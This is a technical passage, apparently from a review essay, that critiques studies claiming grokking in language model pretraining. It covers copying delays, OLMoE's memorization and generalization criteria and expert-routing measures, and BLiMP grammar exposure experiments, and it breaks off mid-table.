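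In steps and tokens, the sequence of events is as follows. The conversions use 524,288 tokens per step.

| Event | Steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads start to form, as Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts | about 780 | 0.4 billion |
| In-context learning score settles | about 4,000 | 2.1 billion |
| Training loss levels off | about 9,500 | 5 billion |
| Copying accuracy is still low | about 19,100 | 10 billion |
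| Copying accuracy surges | about 28,600 | 15 billion |

Lv and colleagues put the second event at 1.85 billion tokens, about 12% fewer than their stated batch size implies. The difference does not affect the order of events.

This reply is stronger than the argument from the training loss because it tries to isolate the relevant skill. It also gives a long delay, roughly 24,600 steps between the score settling and the surge. But the score does not show that the model had fitted examples of copying, because it compares the average loss at two positions, and a model can do better at the 500th token for many reasons, such as knowing the document's topic or style. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not isolate specific behaviors.

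A steady score doesn't show that copying had stopped improving, either. If the loss at the 50th token falls from 3.0 to 2.6 nats while the loss at the 500th falls from 2.5 to 2.1, the score stays at −0.5. Olsson and colleagues warn that new mechanisms may still be developing while the score is constant, since loss is probably harder to reduce when it is already lower.

If the score did show that the model had mastered copying in natural text by step 4,000, that would count against grokking. In a single pass, nearly all of that text is new to the model when the loss is measured, so the model would already have generalized to unseen examples of ordinary copying, and the second condition would fail. The delay would then be between learning ordinary copying and learning a harder task, copying random tokens from a long and cluttered prompt.

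The study meets the third condition, if the surge in accuracy counts as doing well on the task, but it doesn't establish the first two. On this evidence, long-range copying is a case of late skill learning. Lv and colleagues could test for grokking by adding a fixed set of documents to the training text, each containing a random sequence whose opening and ending appear again later in the document. They could repeat these documents many times during training and, at each checkpoint, compare the model's accuracy on these sequences with its accuracy on new ones.

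## Benchmark gains after the training loss settles in OLMoE

Lv and colleagues' copying model had 162 million parameters and was tested on random tokens. The main claim of grokking at a practical scale concerns OLMoE, an openly published language model with 7 billion parameters, tested on the kind of benchmarks that developers use. In *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) compared OLMoE's loss on samples of its training text with its answers to questions on mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry. In mathematics, they found that the loss on some groups of training samples settled 120,000 to 485,000 steps before the model could reliably answer the most similar test questions. They call this local grokking, because separate groups of training data seem to go through memorization and delayed generalization at different times in one run.

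Li, Fan and Zhou make the same claim in *Grokking in Pretraining?* (2026), the version published at the ICLR conference, but they changed some of the vocabulary. They now describe training samples with a settled loss as memorized, instead of calling them "grokking data" as they did in 2025. The criterion for selecting these samples is nearly the same in both versions, and the case for grokking depends on whether that criterion detects memorization.

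### The model and its training data

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Li and colleagues chose it because it was the only large model of this type with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They used ten checkpoints, about 120,000 steps apart, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000.

They also drew 10,000 samples from the training corpus for each of the four subjects, which they call domains. The mathematics samples are web pages with mathematical content, the programming samples are source code, the common-sense samples come from books, and the chemistry samples come from wiki pages that mention organic chemistry.

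The 2025 version describes OLMoE's training as "one-pass", and the 2026 version as "near single-pass". Li and colleagues don't explain the change, but the later wording is more accurate. OLMoE's developers trained it on about 5.1 trillion tokens in roughly 1.22 million steps, which they count as 1.3 epochs. The first pass therefore ended near step 940,000, and the model then saw about 30% of the text a second time. The longest delay in the study ends at step 855,000, still within the first pass, so the second pass cannot have caused any of the delays.

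### When a training sample counts as memorized

Li and colleagues computed the loss of every sample at every checkpoint. A sample counts as memorized from step t* if two conditions hold at every checkpoint t from t* onward:

loss(t) ≤ ε

|loss(t) − loss(T)| ≤ δ

Here T is the final checkpoint. The first condition requires the loss to be low, and the second requires it to stay close to its final value.

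Suppose ε is 1.5 nats, δ is 0.05, and a sample's loss at the ten checkpoints is 2.40, 1.90, 1.62, 1.45, 1.44, 1.42, 1.43, 1.41, 1.42 and 1.42. The sample counts as memorized from the fourth checkpoint, step 370,000, because its loss stays below 1.5 and within 0.05 of its final value, 1.42, from then on. If a sample's loss is still falling by 0.1 per checkpoint at the end of training, it meets the δ condition only at the final checkpoint, where its loss is compared with itself.

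Li and colleagues set δ to 0.05 in all domains. They chose ε separately for each domain, adjusting it in steps of 0.1 until 20–25% of the samples qualified before the final checkpoint, so they fixed the share of qualifying samples in advance. If they applied the same procedure to 10,000 web pages written after OLMoE's training ended, they could still raise ε until about a quarter of the pages had a low enough loss, although the model could not have memorized any of them.

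The thresholds are also too high to indicate memorization. To test whether their results depend on ε, Li and colleagues varied it from 1.5 to 2.0 nats on the chemistry text, and a measure of the model's routing followed the same trend at each threshold. This does not show that any of the thresholds marks memorization. Losses of 1.5 and 2.0 nats correspond to typical probabilities of about 0.22 and 0.14 for the correct token. The mathematics groups had lower losses, which Li and colleagues plot on a scale from 0.5 to 1.5 nats, or typical probabilities from 0.61 down to 0.22. By contrast, a network that has memorized a table of modular sums gets nearly every sum right.

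The lowest-loss quarter of a web corpus probably mixes recurring text such as licenses, which the model may well have memorized, with text that is simply easy to predict. To tell the two apart, Li and colleagues would need to compare each sample with similar text the model had not trained on.

They did compute a validation loss, but on datasets other than the training data. In one comparison across checkpoints, the training loss is between about 1.6 and 1.75 nats and the validation loss is near 2.7. A gap of one nat could suggest memorization if both sets came from the same source, but they don't. In mathematics, the training samples are web pages and the validation set consists of competition problems. In programming, the training samples are general source code and the validation set consists of LeetCode exercises, which programmers use to practice for job interviews. A difference in difficulty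 between the datasets could account for the whole gap.

#### Samples the model had not yet seen

When the loss on a sample settles before the model trains on it, Li and colleagues attribute this to the model combining what it has learned from other text, which they distinguish from the later ability to do new tasks. This matters for their earliest group, the samples that count as memorized at step 5,000. By then, OLMoE had gone through about 0.5% of its first pass, so if the training order was random, it had seen only about 50 of the 10,000 mathematics samples. Unless the group is about that small, the model had not yet trained on most of the samples in it.

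The second condition makes the problem worse, because it requires a sample's loss to be within 0.05 nats of its final value at step 5,000 and at every later checkpoint. The model trained on most of these samples after step 5,000, and their loss barely changed. A drop in loss of 0.05 nats raises a typical probability of 0.22 to only about 0.23. If the model had memorized a sample when it trained on it, the sample's loss should have fallen and stayed lower. The criterion therefore selects samples on which training had little lasting effect.

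The argument is weaker for the later groups. By steps 125,000, 245,000 and 370,000, the model had gone through about 13%, 26% and 39% of its first pass, so it had seen roughly 1,300, 2,600 and 3,900 of the mathematics samples. At most about 2,500 samples qualified in total, so these groups could consist mainly of text the model had already seen. But it would have seen most of that text only once, and Duan and colleagues found that a Pythia model did not memorize the vast majority of passages it saw once.

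### When a test question counts as generalized

A pretrained model continues text and often does not follow instructions, so it may fail a test question by writing something other than an answer. Li and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, for three epochs on instructions with answers. They used MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics problems with solutions, for the mathematics checkpoints, 20,000 programming instructions for the programming checkpoints, and a set of general instructions for the other two domains.

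They then recorded whether each fine-tuned checkpoint answered each test question correctly. They count a question as generalized from the earliest checkpoint after which more than 80% of the answers are correct, counting that checkpoint's own answer, with at most one error. A question that the model first answers correctly at step 855,000 must therefore be correct at all three remaining checkpoints, because two out of three is only 67%.

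Before the analysis, they removed the 10% of test questions that OLMoE was most likely to have seen in pretraining. They identified these with Min-K%++, which uses a model's token probabilities to estimate whether a text was in its training data. Their group analysis then focused on questions that the model answered consistently by the end of pretraining.

### Scores for whole domains

Li and colleagues first compared the growing number of memorized samples in each domain with the model's benchmark score. They report that scores began to rise steadily once enough samples counted as memorized, and that mathematics and programming needed many more memorized samples than common sense and chemistry. The loss on different samples settled at very different training steps. Li and colleagues conclude that language model pretraining does not show global grokking, in which a model memorizes most of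 its training data at about the same time and later generalizes to most test questions.

The 2025 version describes the same comparison more cautiously. Li and colleagues note that accuracy in some domains rose early and later declined, well before many training samples had settled, and that the number of settled samples does not reliably predict when a model generalizes, even within one domain. This is hard to reconcile with a general rule that generalization follows memorization after a delay. The count of settled samples can also only rise, because a sample that qualifies continues to count. Any score that tends to improve during training will therefore seem to follow it.

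### Pairing training text with test questions

The evidence for local grokking comes from smaller groups of training samples and test questions. Li and colleagues grouped the training samples by memorization step and the test questions by generalization step. They used a separate language model to turn each text into a vector, so that texts with similar content have similar vectors, and calculated the average similarity between every training group and every test group in a domain. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to match the groups one to one in the way that maximized total similarity.

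They report results for four pairs in mathematics. The last column accounts for checkpoint spacing, which makes each delay uncertain by up to about one checkpoint interval in either direction.

| Training loss settled at step | Questions correct from step | Reported delay | Possible range of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 | 0 to 125,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 | 245,000 to 485,000 |
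| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 | 245,000 to 490,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 | 365,000 to 610,000 |

Li and colleagues conclude that text the model memorizes later is more difficult and takes longer to lead to generalization. Their measurements are coarse for such a claim, since the delays are only one, three, three and four checkpoint intervals long. The two three-interval delays, 365,000 and 370,000, differ only because the checkpoints are slightly unevenly spaced, and the first delay could be close to zero. Difficulty is also not measured separately, but inferred only from how late a group's loss settled.

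The pairing is also imprecise. All groups in a domain contain the same kind of material, so their average similarities may differ very little, but the Hungarian method returns a best match however small the differences are. A web page about mathematics and a competition problem can share vocabulary without requiring the same skill. In Power and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the unseen equations came from the same table as the training equations.

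### Why every group shows a jump

Li and colleagues present the shape of the curves as evidence of a qualitative transition, but the way they formed the groups guarantees most of that shape. In each pair, the training loss is flat, while the test accuracy stays low for a long time and then rises abruptly to a near-perfect score.

Each group of training samples contains those whose loss stays nearly constant from a certain checkpoint on, so the group's loss must be flat after that checkpoint. Each group of test questions contains those the model answers correctly from a certain checkpoint on but did not answer correctly on a consistent basis before, so the group's accuracy must jump at that checkpoint.

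Random answers produce the same pattern. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the model answers each of 10,000 questions correctly at each of the ten checkpoints. By chance, about 78 questions will be wrong at the fourth checkpoint and correct at all six that follow. The accuracy of this group is about 50% at the first three checkpoints, 0% at the fourth and 100% from the fifth on. If this group were plotted next to any training group that settled earlier, it would look like a delayed jump in generalization, although the model had learned nothing.

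OLMoE did get better at these questions during pretraining, and its answers are not coin flips. But the example shows that neither the jump nor its steepness adds any evidence, which leaves only the order of events within each pair and the pattern of delays across pairs as evidence.

#### How often the order would arise by chance

If the timing of the two groups in a pair were unrelated, ten checkpoints would give 100 equally likely combinations. The question group would come later than the training-text group in 45 of them, earlier in 45, and at the same checkpoint in 10, so a positive delay would appear 45% of the time.

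It would appear more often for groups that settle early, because more checkpoints remain after them. For a group that settles at the first checkpoint, nine of the ten possible test groups come later. For the next three groups, eight, seven and six of them do. Since no test group can appear in two pairs, the probability that all four delays are positive is

(6 × 6 × 6 × 6) / (10 × 9 × 8 × 7) = 1,296 / 5,040 ≈ 26%

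Four positive delays are therefore unsurprising when the four training groups are the earliest ones. Li and colleagues focused on early groups because these leave more checkpoints for observing what happens next.

The growing delays are better evidence that the two timings are related. Only 126 of the 5,040 possible matches (2.5%) give four positive delays with none shorter than the one before, counted in checkpoint intervals. If the matches were random, later groups would also tend to have shorter delays, because they have fewer checkpoints left.

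But the timings could be related without memorization. Simple text may resemble simple questions, and advanced text may resemble advanced questions, and a model would learn the simple material first in both. Liu and colleagues found a similar order across language models, with multistep arithmetic among the last skills to appear. Advanced questions may also require several skills that predicting the text does not. The gap between predicting a text well and solving the matching problems would then grow with difficulty, as the four delays do.

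#### The pairs outside the report

The one-to-one matching has another consequence. Suppose that each of the ten checkpoints has a training group and a test group. The delays of all ten pairs must then add up to zero, because

sum of delays = sum of the ten test steps − sum of the ten training steps

and both sums contain the same ten numbers. The four reported delays total 1,340,000 steps. The other six pairs must therefore have delays that total −1,340,000 steps, an average of about −223,000. In at least three of them, the model would have answered the test questions before the loss on the matching training text settled. The test groups from steps 5,000, 245,000 and 370,000 remain unmatched after the four reported pairs, and each of them would have to go with a training group from step 490,000 or later.

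Some checkpoints may have no group. For example, OLMoE plausibly could not reliably answer any mathematics question at step 5,000. The delays would then no longer sum to zero, but if every remaining test group has a partner, at least two pairs would still show generalization before memorization. A model that sometimes generalizes before it memorizes and sometimes afterwards does not fit the account of local grokking well. The four reported pairs cannot establish a general delay unless the other pairs show it too.

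### The test questions and the fine-tuning

Li and colleagues state that they used 10,000 test samples from a benchmark in each domain, but two of the four benchmarks are smaller than that. The programming test, HumanEval+, has 164 problems, and the chemistry test, the college chemistry part of a large collection of exam questions called MMLU, has 100 test questions. Removing the 10% that the model was most likely to have seen leaves about 148 problems and 90 questions. CommonsenseQA, the common-sense benchmark, has about 12,000 questions across all its parts, so it could supply 10,000.

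If the chemistry questions were spread evenly over the ten checkpoints, each group would contain nine questions. With 90 questions and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so small changes in accuracy between checkpoints may be noise. Li and colleagues might have counted several answers to the same question, but this would not make the questions more varied.

The mathematics test has enough samples, but many of its questions probably resemble problems that the model had just trained on for three epochs. The test comes from a pool of model-written solutions to the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems. MetaMathQA, the set used for fine-tuning in mathematics, consists of rewritten training problems from MATH and GSM8K. A correct answer might therefore partly reflect what the model learned in fine-tuning. The filter for contaminated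 questions does not address this overlap, because it looks for text from pretraining. All four delays that Li and colleagues report come from mathematics.

Muckatira and colleagues also argue that the fine-tuning step leaves unclear whether pretraining alone produced the observed pattern. All ten checkpoints went through the same fine-tuning, so systematic differences between their scores must originate in pretraining. But a later checkpoint can score better either because it already had the skill or because it learned the skill more readily from the fine-tuning examples. Li and colleagues measure the delay until the model can answer a question after fine-tuning, which may be well before or after the pretrained model itself could answer it.

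Li and colleagues made two checks that bear on this objection. In the common-sense domain, they doubled the LoRA rank, which sets the number of additional weights, from 32 to 64, and the correlations between their routing measures and test accuracy hardly changed. They also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 55 million parameters, tested it without fine-tuning, and again found strong correlations. Both checks concern the routing measures, so neither shows how the delays in mathematics would change if the researchers tested OLMoE's checkpoints directly, for example by comparing the probabilities the model gives to correct and incorrect answers.

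Muckatira and colleagues also object that Li and colleagues' study defines grokking through the training loss and has no validation split. The study's validation sets don't answer this, because they come from other sources and are used only for correlations. In their own grammar experiment, Muckatira and colleagues instead divide test sentences by whether a key phrase had appeared in the training text.

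Without such a split, the study doesn't establish the first two conditions for grokking. A settled loss doesn't show that the model fitted specific examples, and answering the benchmark questions is a different task from predicting the web pages paired with them. The third condition holds for the four reported pairs, although the exact delays are uncertain. The model later answered questions that it had failed at earlier checkpoints, which fits late skill learning.

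### A split that the training order provides

Researchers who can reconstruct OLMoE's training order could run a stricter test. At each checkpoint in the first pass through the corpus, they could compare the loss on documents that the model has already trained on with the loss on documents that it has not. At step 370,000, for instance, the model had trained on about 39% of the mathematics pages. If the training order was random, the two sets of documents are equally difficult on average.

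A model that has memorized its training pages would have a lower loss on them than on unseen pages. Grokking would require this gap to open for a particular kind of text and then close because the loss on the unseen pages falls. If no gap ever opens, the model was not fitting particular pages, and the later benchmark gains need another explanation. Morris and colleagues' formula predicts almost no gap for the average page of a corpus this large. Text that recurs in several documents would need separate treatment, because an unseen page can consist mostly of text the model has already seen.

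The comparison would work only until about step 940,000, when the first pass ends and no unseen pages remain, but that is long enough to cover all four reported delays. The comparison would require no fine-tuning, because pretraining minimizes the loss on web pages.

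## Expert routing in OLMoE as a measure of generalization

It is unclear what changed inside OLMoE during the reported delays, while its loss on a group of texts stayed flat. In small networks that grok, Nanda and colleagues tracked the general rule as it formed, before test accuracy rose. Li and colleagues looked for a similar hidden change in OLMoE's routing, meaning which experts process which text. They report that related texts come to use more similar experts after the loss settles, and that two measures of routing correlate with benchmark scores far more strongly than the loss does. If they are right, developers could monitor generalization without fine-tuning and testing each checkpoint. But the correlations appear to come from only four to six checkpoints, and the theory behind them assumes a router that never changes.

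### Pathways and the distance between them

OLMoE has 16 layers, each with 64 experts and a router that gives every expert a weight for each token (Muennighoff, Soldaini et al., *OLMoE*, 2025). The weights add up to 1, and the 8 experts with the largest weights process the token. Different tokens go to different experts, so a long text can use far more than 8 experts per layer.

Li and colleagues reduce this to one list of experts per layer. For each text, they

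1. average each expert's weight over all the tokens,
2. rank the experts by this average, and
3. keep experts from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds 0.7.

The text's pathway is its 16 lists in order. Suppose that in one layer the router gives experts 3, 1 and 5 average weights of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.15 for a text. The first two add up to 0.60 and the third brings the total to 0.75, so the list is 3, 1, 5. For a second text, the router gives expert 3 a weight of 0.45 and expert 5 a weight of 0.30, so the list is 3, 5.

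The edit distance between two pathways is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. For example, if the lists for one layer are 3, 1, 5 and 3, 5, one deletion makes them equal. If the lists for the next layer are 9, 1 and 9, 2, one replacement makes them equal, so the distance over both layers is 2. The researchers average this distance over pairs of texts at each checkpoint.

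The distance between two texts depends on the order and length of their expert lists, as well as on which experts they share. For example, the lists 3, 1, 5 and 1, 3, 5 contain the same experts but are two edits apart. If the router concentrates its weight on fewer experts, the lists get shorter, which tends to reduce the distance.

The unit of distance is also unclear. Average distances are mostly above 500 for whole pathways but between about 6 and 16 for single layers. Sixteen layers at 16 edits each would total only 256, so the whole-pathway distances probably count characters in the written lists of experts. Replacing expert 13 with expert 14 would then count as one edit, and replacing it with expert 27 as two, even though the numbers are arbitrary labels.

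### Consistency between layers

The second measure describes a single text. The router in each layer stores a vector for every expert. For each layer, the researchers add up these vectors, each multiplied by the text's routing weight for that expert, to get one vector e for the layer. They then compare neighboring layers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The published formula is

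C = 1 − (1 / (L − 1)) × sum of [cos(e_ℓ, e_ℓ₊₁) / m]

where L is the number of layers, the sum runs over the L − 1 neighboring pairs, and m is the largest of their cosines. The researchers also add a tiny constant to m to avoid division by zero.

With three layers and cosines of 0.8 and 0.4, the two ratios are 1 and 0.5, their average is 0.75, and C is 0.25. If both cosines are 0.8, C is 0. A higher C therefore means less smooth routing, as Li and colleagues note below the formula.

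They nevertheless call C "pathway consistency", report that it rises during training, and interpret its positive correlation with accuracy as a sign that smoother routing goes with better performance. With the formula as printed, the correlation would mean that smoother routing goes with worse performance. They may have left out the subtraction from 1 when they computed the values, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. The labels on one of their plots also seem to be swapped, since it shows distances of about 0.3 and consistencies of about 690.

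Dividing by m causes another problem. If every cosine were only 0.1, all the ratios would be 1 and C would again be 0. The formula measures how uniform the similarity between layers is, so a text whose routing changes sharply at every layer can get the same value as one whose routing barely changes.

### How routing changed after the loss settled

Li and colleagues measured routing on the groups of training texts whose loss had become low and stable. Early in pretraining, most texts took nearly the same route through the model's experts. The routes then diverged, which the researchers attribute to the model memorizing individual texts. After the loss on a group settled, the routes of its texts became more similar, which the researchers interpret as the model finding shared ways to process related material.

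The changes are modest in some domains. Distances for mathematics range from about 520 to 550, a variation of around 6%, while those for common sense range from about 480 to 580. For a group that settled at step 245,000, distance fell most steeply in the first layers, fell less in the deeper ones, and rose in the last layer. Li and colleagues suggest that early layers come to share general processing while the last layers stay flexible.

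All of this assumes that a settled loss marks memorization, but the way they selected the groups doesn't establish that. They also don't report distances for comparable texts whose loss hadn't settled, or for texts that the model had never trained on. If pathways for unseen text also converged, the change would reflect the model's general development and wouldn't be evidence about the texts it had memorized. They also didn't test the measures on a network known to grok. Testing them on a small mixture-of-experts model trained on modular addition, for instance, would show whether pathways converge between memorization and generalization.

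### Correlations with benchmark scores

The table gives the researchers' correlation coefficients between each measure and test accuracy across OLMoE checkpoints. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to −1 or 1 when two quantities follow a nearly straight-line relationship.

| Measure | Mathematics | Programming | Common sense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
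| Pathway consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Training loss, moving average | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

The two routing measures correlate strongly with accuracy in every domain. The correlations for loss are weaker and change sign between domains. Most of them are positive, although a useful loss should fall as accuracy rises.

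#### The number of checkpoints

Li and colleagues calculated these correlations only from the point where accuracy in a domain began to rise steadily, and they don't give the number of checkpoints this left. Their rank correlations make it possible to estimate the number. A rank correlation compares only the order of the values. If two quantities rise together over n checkpoints, except that one of them has the same value at two neighboring checkpoints, their rank correlation is

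√(1 − 6 / (n³ − n))

| Checkpoints | Rank correlation with one tie |
|---|---|
| 4 | √0.9 ≈ 0.9487 |
| 5 | √0.95 ≈ 0.9747 |
| 6 | √(17/17.5) ≈ 0.9856 |
| 10 | 0.9970 |

The first three values match the published results to four decimals. Both routing measures have an absolute rank correlation of 0.9487 in mathematics and chemistry and 0.9747 in common sense, while consistency has 0.9856 in programming. The correlations therefore probably come from four checkpoints each in mathematics and chemistry, five in common sense and six in programming, although five checkpoints with two ties would also give 0.9487. The rank correlations for loss in programming fit five checkpoints instead of six, so the rows for that domain may not cover the same period.

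Any two steady trends correlate strongly over so few points. Suppose accuracy at four checkpoints is 40%, 50%, 50% and 55%. The checkpoint numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 have a correlation of 0.92 with these scores and a rank correlation of 0.9487. The total electricity used during training would correlate about as strongly. Li and colleagues compare their measures with the loss but not with the number of training steps, which would show whether routing adds any information.

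Even without a trend, four points are too few to establish a correlation. For four pairs of independent, normally distributed random numbers, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so about one set in 13 has a correlation of at least 0.925 in absolute value. The chemistry results also show that a high correlation can mean little here. Training loss has a rank correlation of 0.9487 with accuracy, the same as pathway consistency, but in the direction that the researchers consider wrong for a loss.

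Muennighoff and colleagues released a checkpoint every 5,000 steps, more than 200 in total, and Li's team used ten of them. With more checkpoints, Li's team could test whether distance falls faster during periods when accuracy rises faster. This would remove the trend that both quantities share simply because training goes on.

### Controls for changes in the whole router

Pathways could also converge because of a general change in how the router distributes text. OLMoE's training includes a load-balancing loss, which penalizes sending too many tokens to a few experts. Li and colleagues ran two checks to rule out such effects.

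In the first check, they measured the distance between mathematics texts and program code. It fluctuated without steadily declining, while the distance between settled texts within a domain fell. This is the better of the two checks, because a change that made all pathways more similar should have brought the two domains closer together as well. But it covers only one pair of domains, and the researchers don't say whether they limited it to texts with a settled loss, as they did within domains. The different trends could therefore come partly from how they selected the texts.

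The second check used routing entropy, which is high when a text's routing weight is spread evenly over the experts and low when a few experts dominate. Across 141,530 pairs of texts, entropy and pathway distance had a correlation of only 0.24, so entropy explained about 6% of the variation in distance. But the pairs combine mathematics and code from many checkpoints. Most of the variation may come from differences between texts, in which case the correlation would be weak evidence about a small decline over time in one group.

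There is also evidence that OLMoE's routing changed as a whole. In *Three Phases of Expert Routing*, Mouzouni (2026) examined 20 OLMoE checkpoints and fitted a number that describes how strongly the router favors an even load across experts over the best expert for each token. The number rose from about 14 at step 5,000 to a peak of 36–39 around steps 30,000 to 40,000. It stayed between 24 and 28 from step 100,000 to step 400,000, then fell to 8.5 by the end of training. During that fall, normalized routing entropy only moved from 0.980 to 0.974, so a correlation with entropy could miss this kind of change.

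The same data suggest another explanation for the early divergence of pathways. Normalized entropy rose from 0.923 at step 5,000 to 0.980 at step 200,000, as the router learned to spread tokens over more experts. This would have made texts share fewer experts even if the model had memorized nothing. Mouzouni also used only 50 short texts per checkpoint. A second model, OpenMoE-8B, showed a similar rise and fall much later in its training, so the timing differs between models.

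The researchers also varied the loss threshold and the LoRA rank, which made little difference. They then varied the weight threshold that decides which experts enter a pathway, and distance on the chemistry text fell at all four weight thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8. The results thus don't depend on one particular setting, but none of these checks makes up for the small number of checkpoints.

### How early OLMoE's routing settles

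In the first version of their paper, *OLMoE* (2024), the model's developers had already studied when its routing settles. They define router saturation as the share of a token's experts at one checkpoint that the final model also chooses for that token. Random choices would give 12.5%, since 8 of 64 experts are active. Depending on the layer, saturation was up to about 60% at step 5,000 and up to about 80% after 40% of pretraining. The developers describe step 5,000 as 1% of pretraining, though it is closer to 0.4% of the 1.22 million steps.

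Other mixture-of-experts models show the same pattern. In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), saturation rose sharply within the first few thousand steps and exceeded 70% in most layers by the middle of training. *On DeepSeekMoE* (2025) reports early saturation in language models with 158 million and 679 million parameters.

OLMoE had therefore fixed much of its routing by the first checkpoint that Li's team used, long before the benchmark gains they want to explain. This doesn't contradict their findings, because saturation doesn't depend on the order of the eight experts, while edit distance does. The expert with the largest weight took longer to settle than the group of eight, so pathways could still change late in training.

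The saturation results in *OLMoE* make it more likely that the late routing changes Li and colleagues found occur because early layers take longer to settle on all text, including text the model has never memorized. *OLMoE* reports that routing settled earlier in later layers and that the first layer was by far the slowest. Li and colleagues likewise found the largest late changes in the first layers. *OLMoE* measured saturation on ordinary web text from a validation set, without selecting texts by their loss.

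### The generalization bound

Li and colleagues also derive a generalization bound, an upper limit on the error of a trained model on new inputs. It applies to a model with a single mixture-of-experts layer and adds up three terms. The first is bias, which grows when regularization keeps the model from fitting the right answers. The second, variance, is proportional to

σ² × d / n

where σ² is the amount of random noise in the training answers, n is the number of training examples, and d is the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent patterns the model can fit. The third term reflects the noise alone and shrinks as n grows.

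The effective dimension links the bound to routing. The theory treats two inputs as similar if the router sends them to the same experts and those experts respond to them in similar ways. The similarities between all training inputs form a matrix, and each of its eigenvalues μ measures the strength of one independent pattern. With λ as the strength of regularization,

d = sum of μ / (μ + λ)

With two inputs and λ = 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1 if the inputs share no experts, so d = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the model treats the inputs as identical, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, so d = 2/3. More similar pathways therefore reduce the variance term, which is the researchers' theoretical reason to expect better generalization when pathways converge.

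However, sharing pathways can increase the bias. If the two inputs require opposite answers, +1 and −1, the bias term is four times as large when the model treats them as identical. Shared pathways improve the bound only if the inputs that share them need similar answers.

The bound also assumes that the router is fixed, that only the experts learn, and that the experts' weights stay so close to their random starting values that the model's output changes almost linearly with them. Under these assumptions, one can compare models with different fixed routers, but the bound can't explain why a router changes during pretraining or why such a change would raise benchmark scores. Nor does it predict a delay, since it has no variable for training time.

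The accompanying experiment also does not show how edit distance or effective dimension relates to error on new inputs. The researchers trained small models with 16 experts on 200 artificial data points, giving each model a different random router that stayed frozen. Across these separate models, larger edit distances went with larger effective dimensions.

### Repeats on other models

Only Li and colleagues themselves have repeated both measurements, using the 55-million-parameter model that they tested without fine-tuning. They trained this model, nanoMoE, on about 25 billion tokens of web text. After the loss on a group of texts settled, pathway distance fell and consistency rose, as in OLMoE. Both measures correlated with accuracy on four common-sense benchmarks, with absolute correlations of 0.81 to 1.00. But the texts in the settled groups were even further from being memorized than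 those in OLMoE. Li and colleagues plot the loss of these groups on an axis that starts at 2.2 nats, where the typical probability of the correct token is only about 0.11.

The correlations again seem to be based on few points. The researchers tested ten checkpoints, but every rank correlation is a multiple of 0.1, as it would be for five checkpoints without ties. One ordinary correlation is exactly −1.0000, which measured scores would rarely produce, so it may be a misprint. The paper also cites work on two larger models, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen3-MoE, in which encouraging similar pathways for related inputs improved results. That work, some of it by the same researchers, adapted models after pretraining, so it isn't evidence of how routing develops during pretraining.

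Other studies of OLMoE use different measures. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) found that stronger performance often coincided with more active experts and fewer active neurons within each expert. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compared router scores with how strongly the chosen experts' internal units responded at eleven checkpoints. The correlation declined after step 20,000 but stayed positive. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) tracks individual neurons in OLMoE and OpenMoE because the neurons inside experts may change even when routing is stable.

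Li's team compared how quickly different weights settled in OLMoE and found that the router's weights settled fastest and the experts' weights slowest. Some of the late learning may therefore take place inside the experts. A list of expert numbers wouldn't record those changes, so routing may not fully explain late benchmark gains.

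## Grammar in small models trained on web text

The copying and OLMoE studies could not separate task examples the model had trained on from comparable new ones. Muckatira and colleagues, writing partly in response to the OLMoE study, approximated this split by sorting grammar questions by whether a short phrase from each question occurs in the model's training text. On five kinds of question, small language models reached 80% accuracy 100 to 900 steps earlier on questions with such a phrase than on the others. However, this sorting also tends to separate common words from rare ones, which could produce the same delay without any memorization.

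### Minimal pairs and critical phrases

The questions come from *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a grammar benchmark with 1,000 minimal pairs for each of 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, all generated from templates. The two sentences in a minimal pair differ in one small respect that makes one of them ungrammatical, as in "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model answers correctly if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. A pretrained model can be tested this way without fine-tuning. When native speakers judged a sample of the pairs, the majority chose the intended sentence 96.4% of the time.

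For each pair, Muckatira and colleagues extracted a critical phrase from both sentences, made up of the word that differs and the context needed to judge it, here "this sketch" and "this sketches". They then searched the training text for exact matches. A pair counts as exposed if either phrase occurs anywhere in the text the model trained on, and as unexposed otherwise. The exposed pairs stand in for a training set and the unexposed pairs for a validation set.

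The models use the Llama architecture and have 35, 60 or 130 million parameters. The researchers trained them on C4, a collection of English web text, for 2,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of up to 256 tokens. This was about 200 million tokens in total, excluding padding. The lag is the number of steps between the first checkpoint at which a model reaches 80% accuracy on the exposed pairs and the first at which it does so on the unexposed pairs. Because the researchers saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, the lag is uncertain by up to 100 steps in either direction.

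### The lag between exposed and unexposed pairs

The main results come from three runs of the 60-million-parameter model with different random seeds. Six BLiMP datasets were suitable for the comparison:

| Dataset | Exposed pairs | Unexposed pairs | Lag in each run (steps) | Runs with a significant lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement 1 | 873 | 127 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
| Determiner–noun agreement 2 | 883 | 117 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
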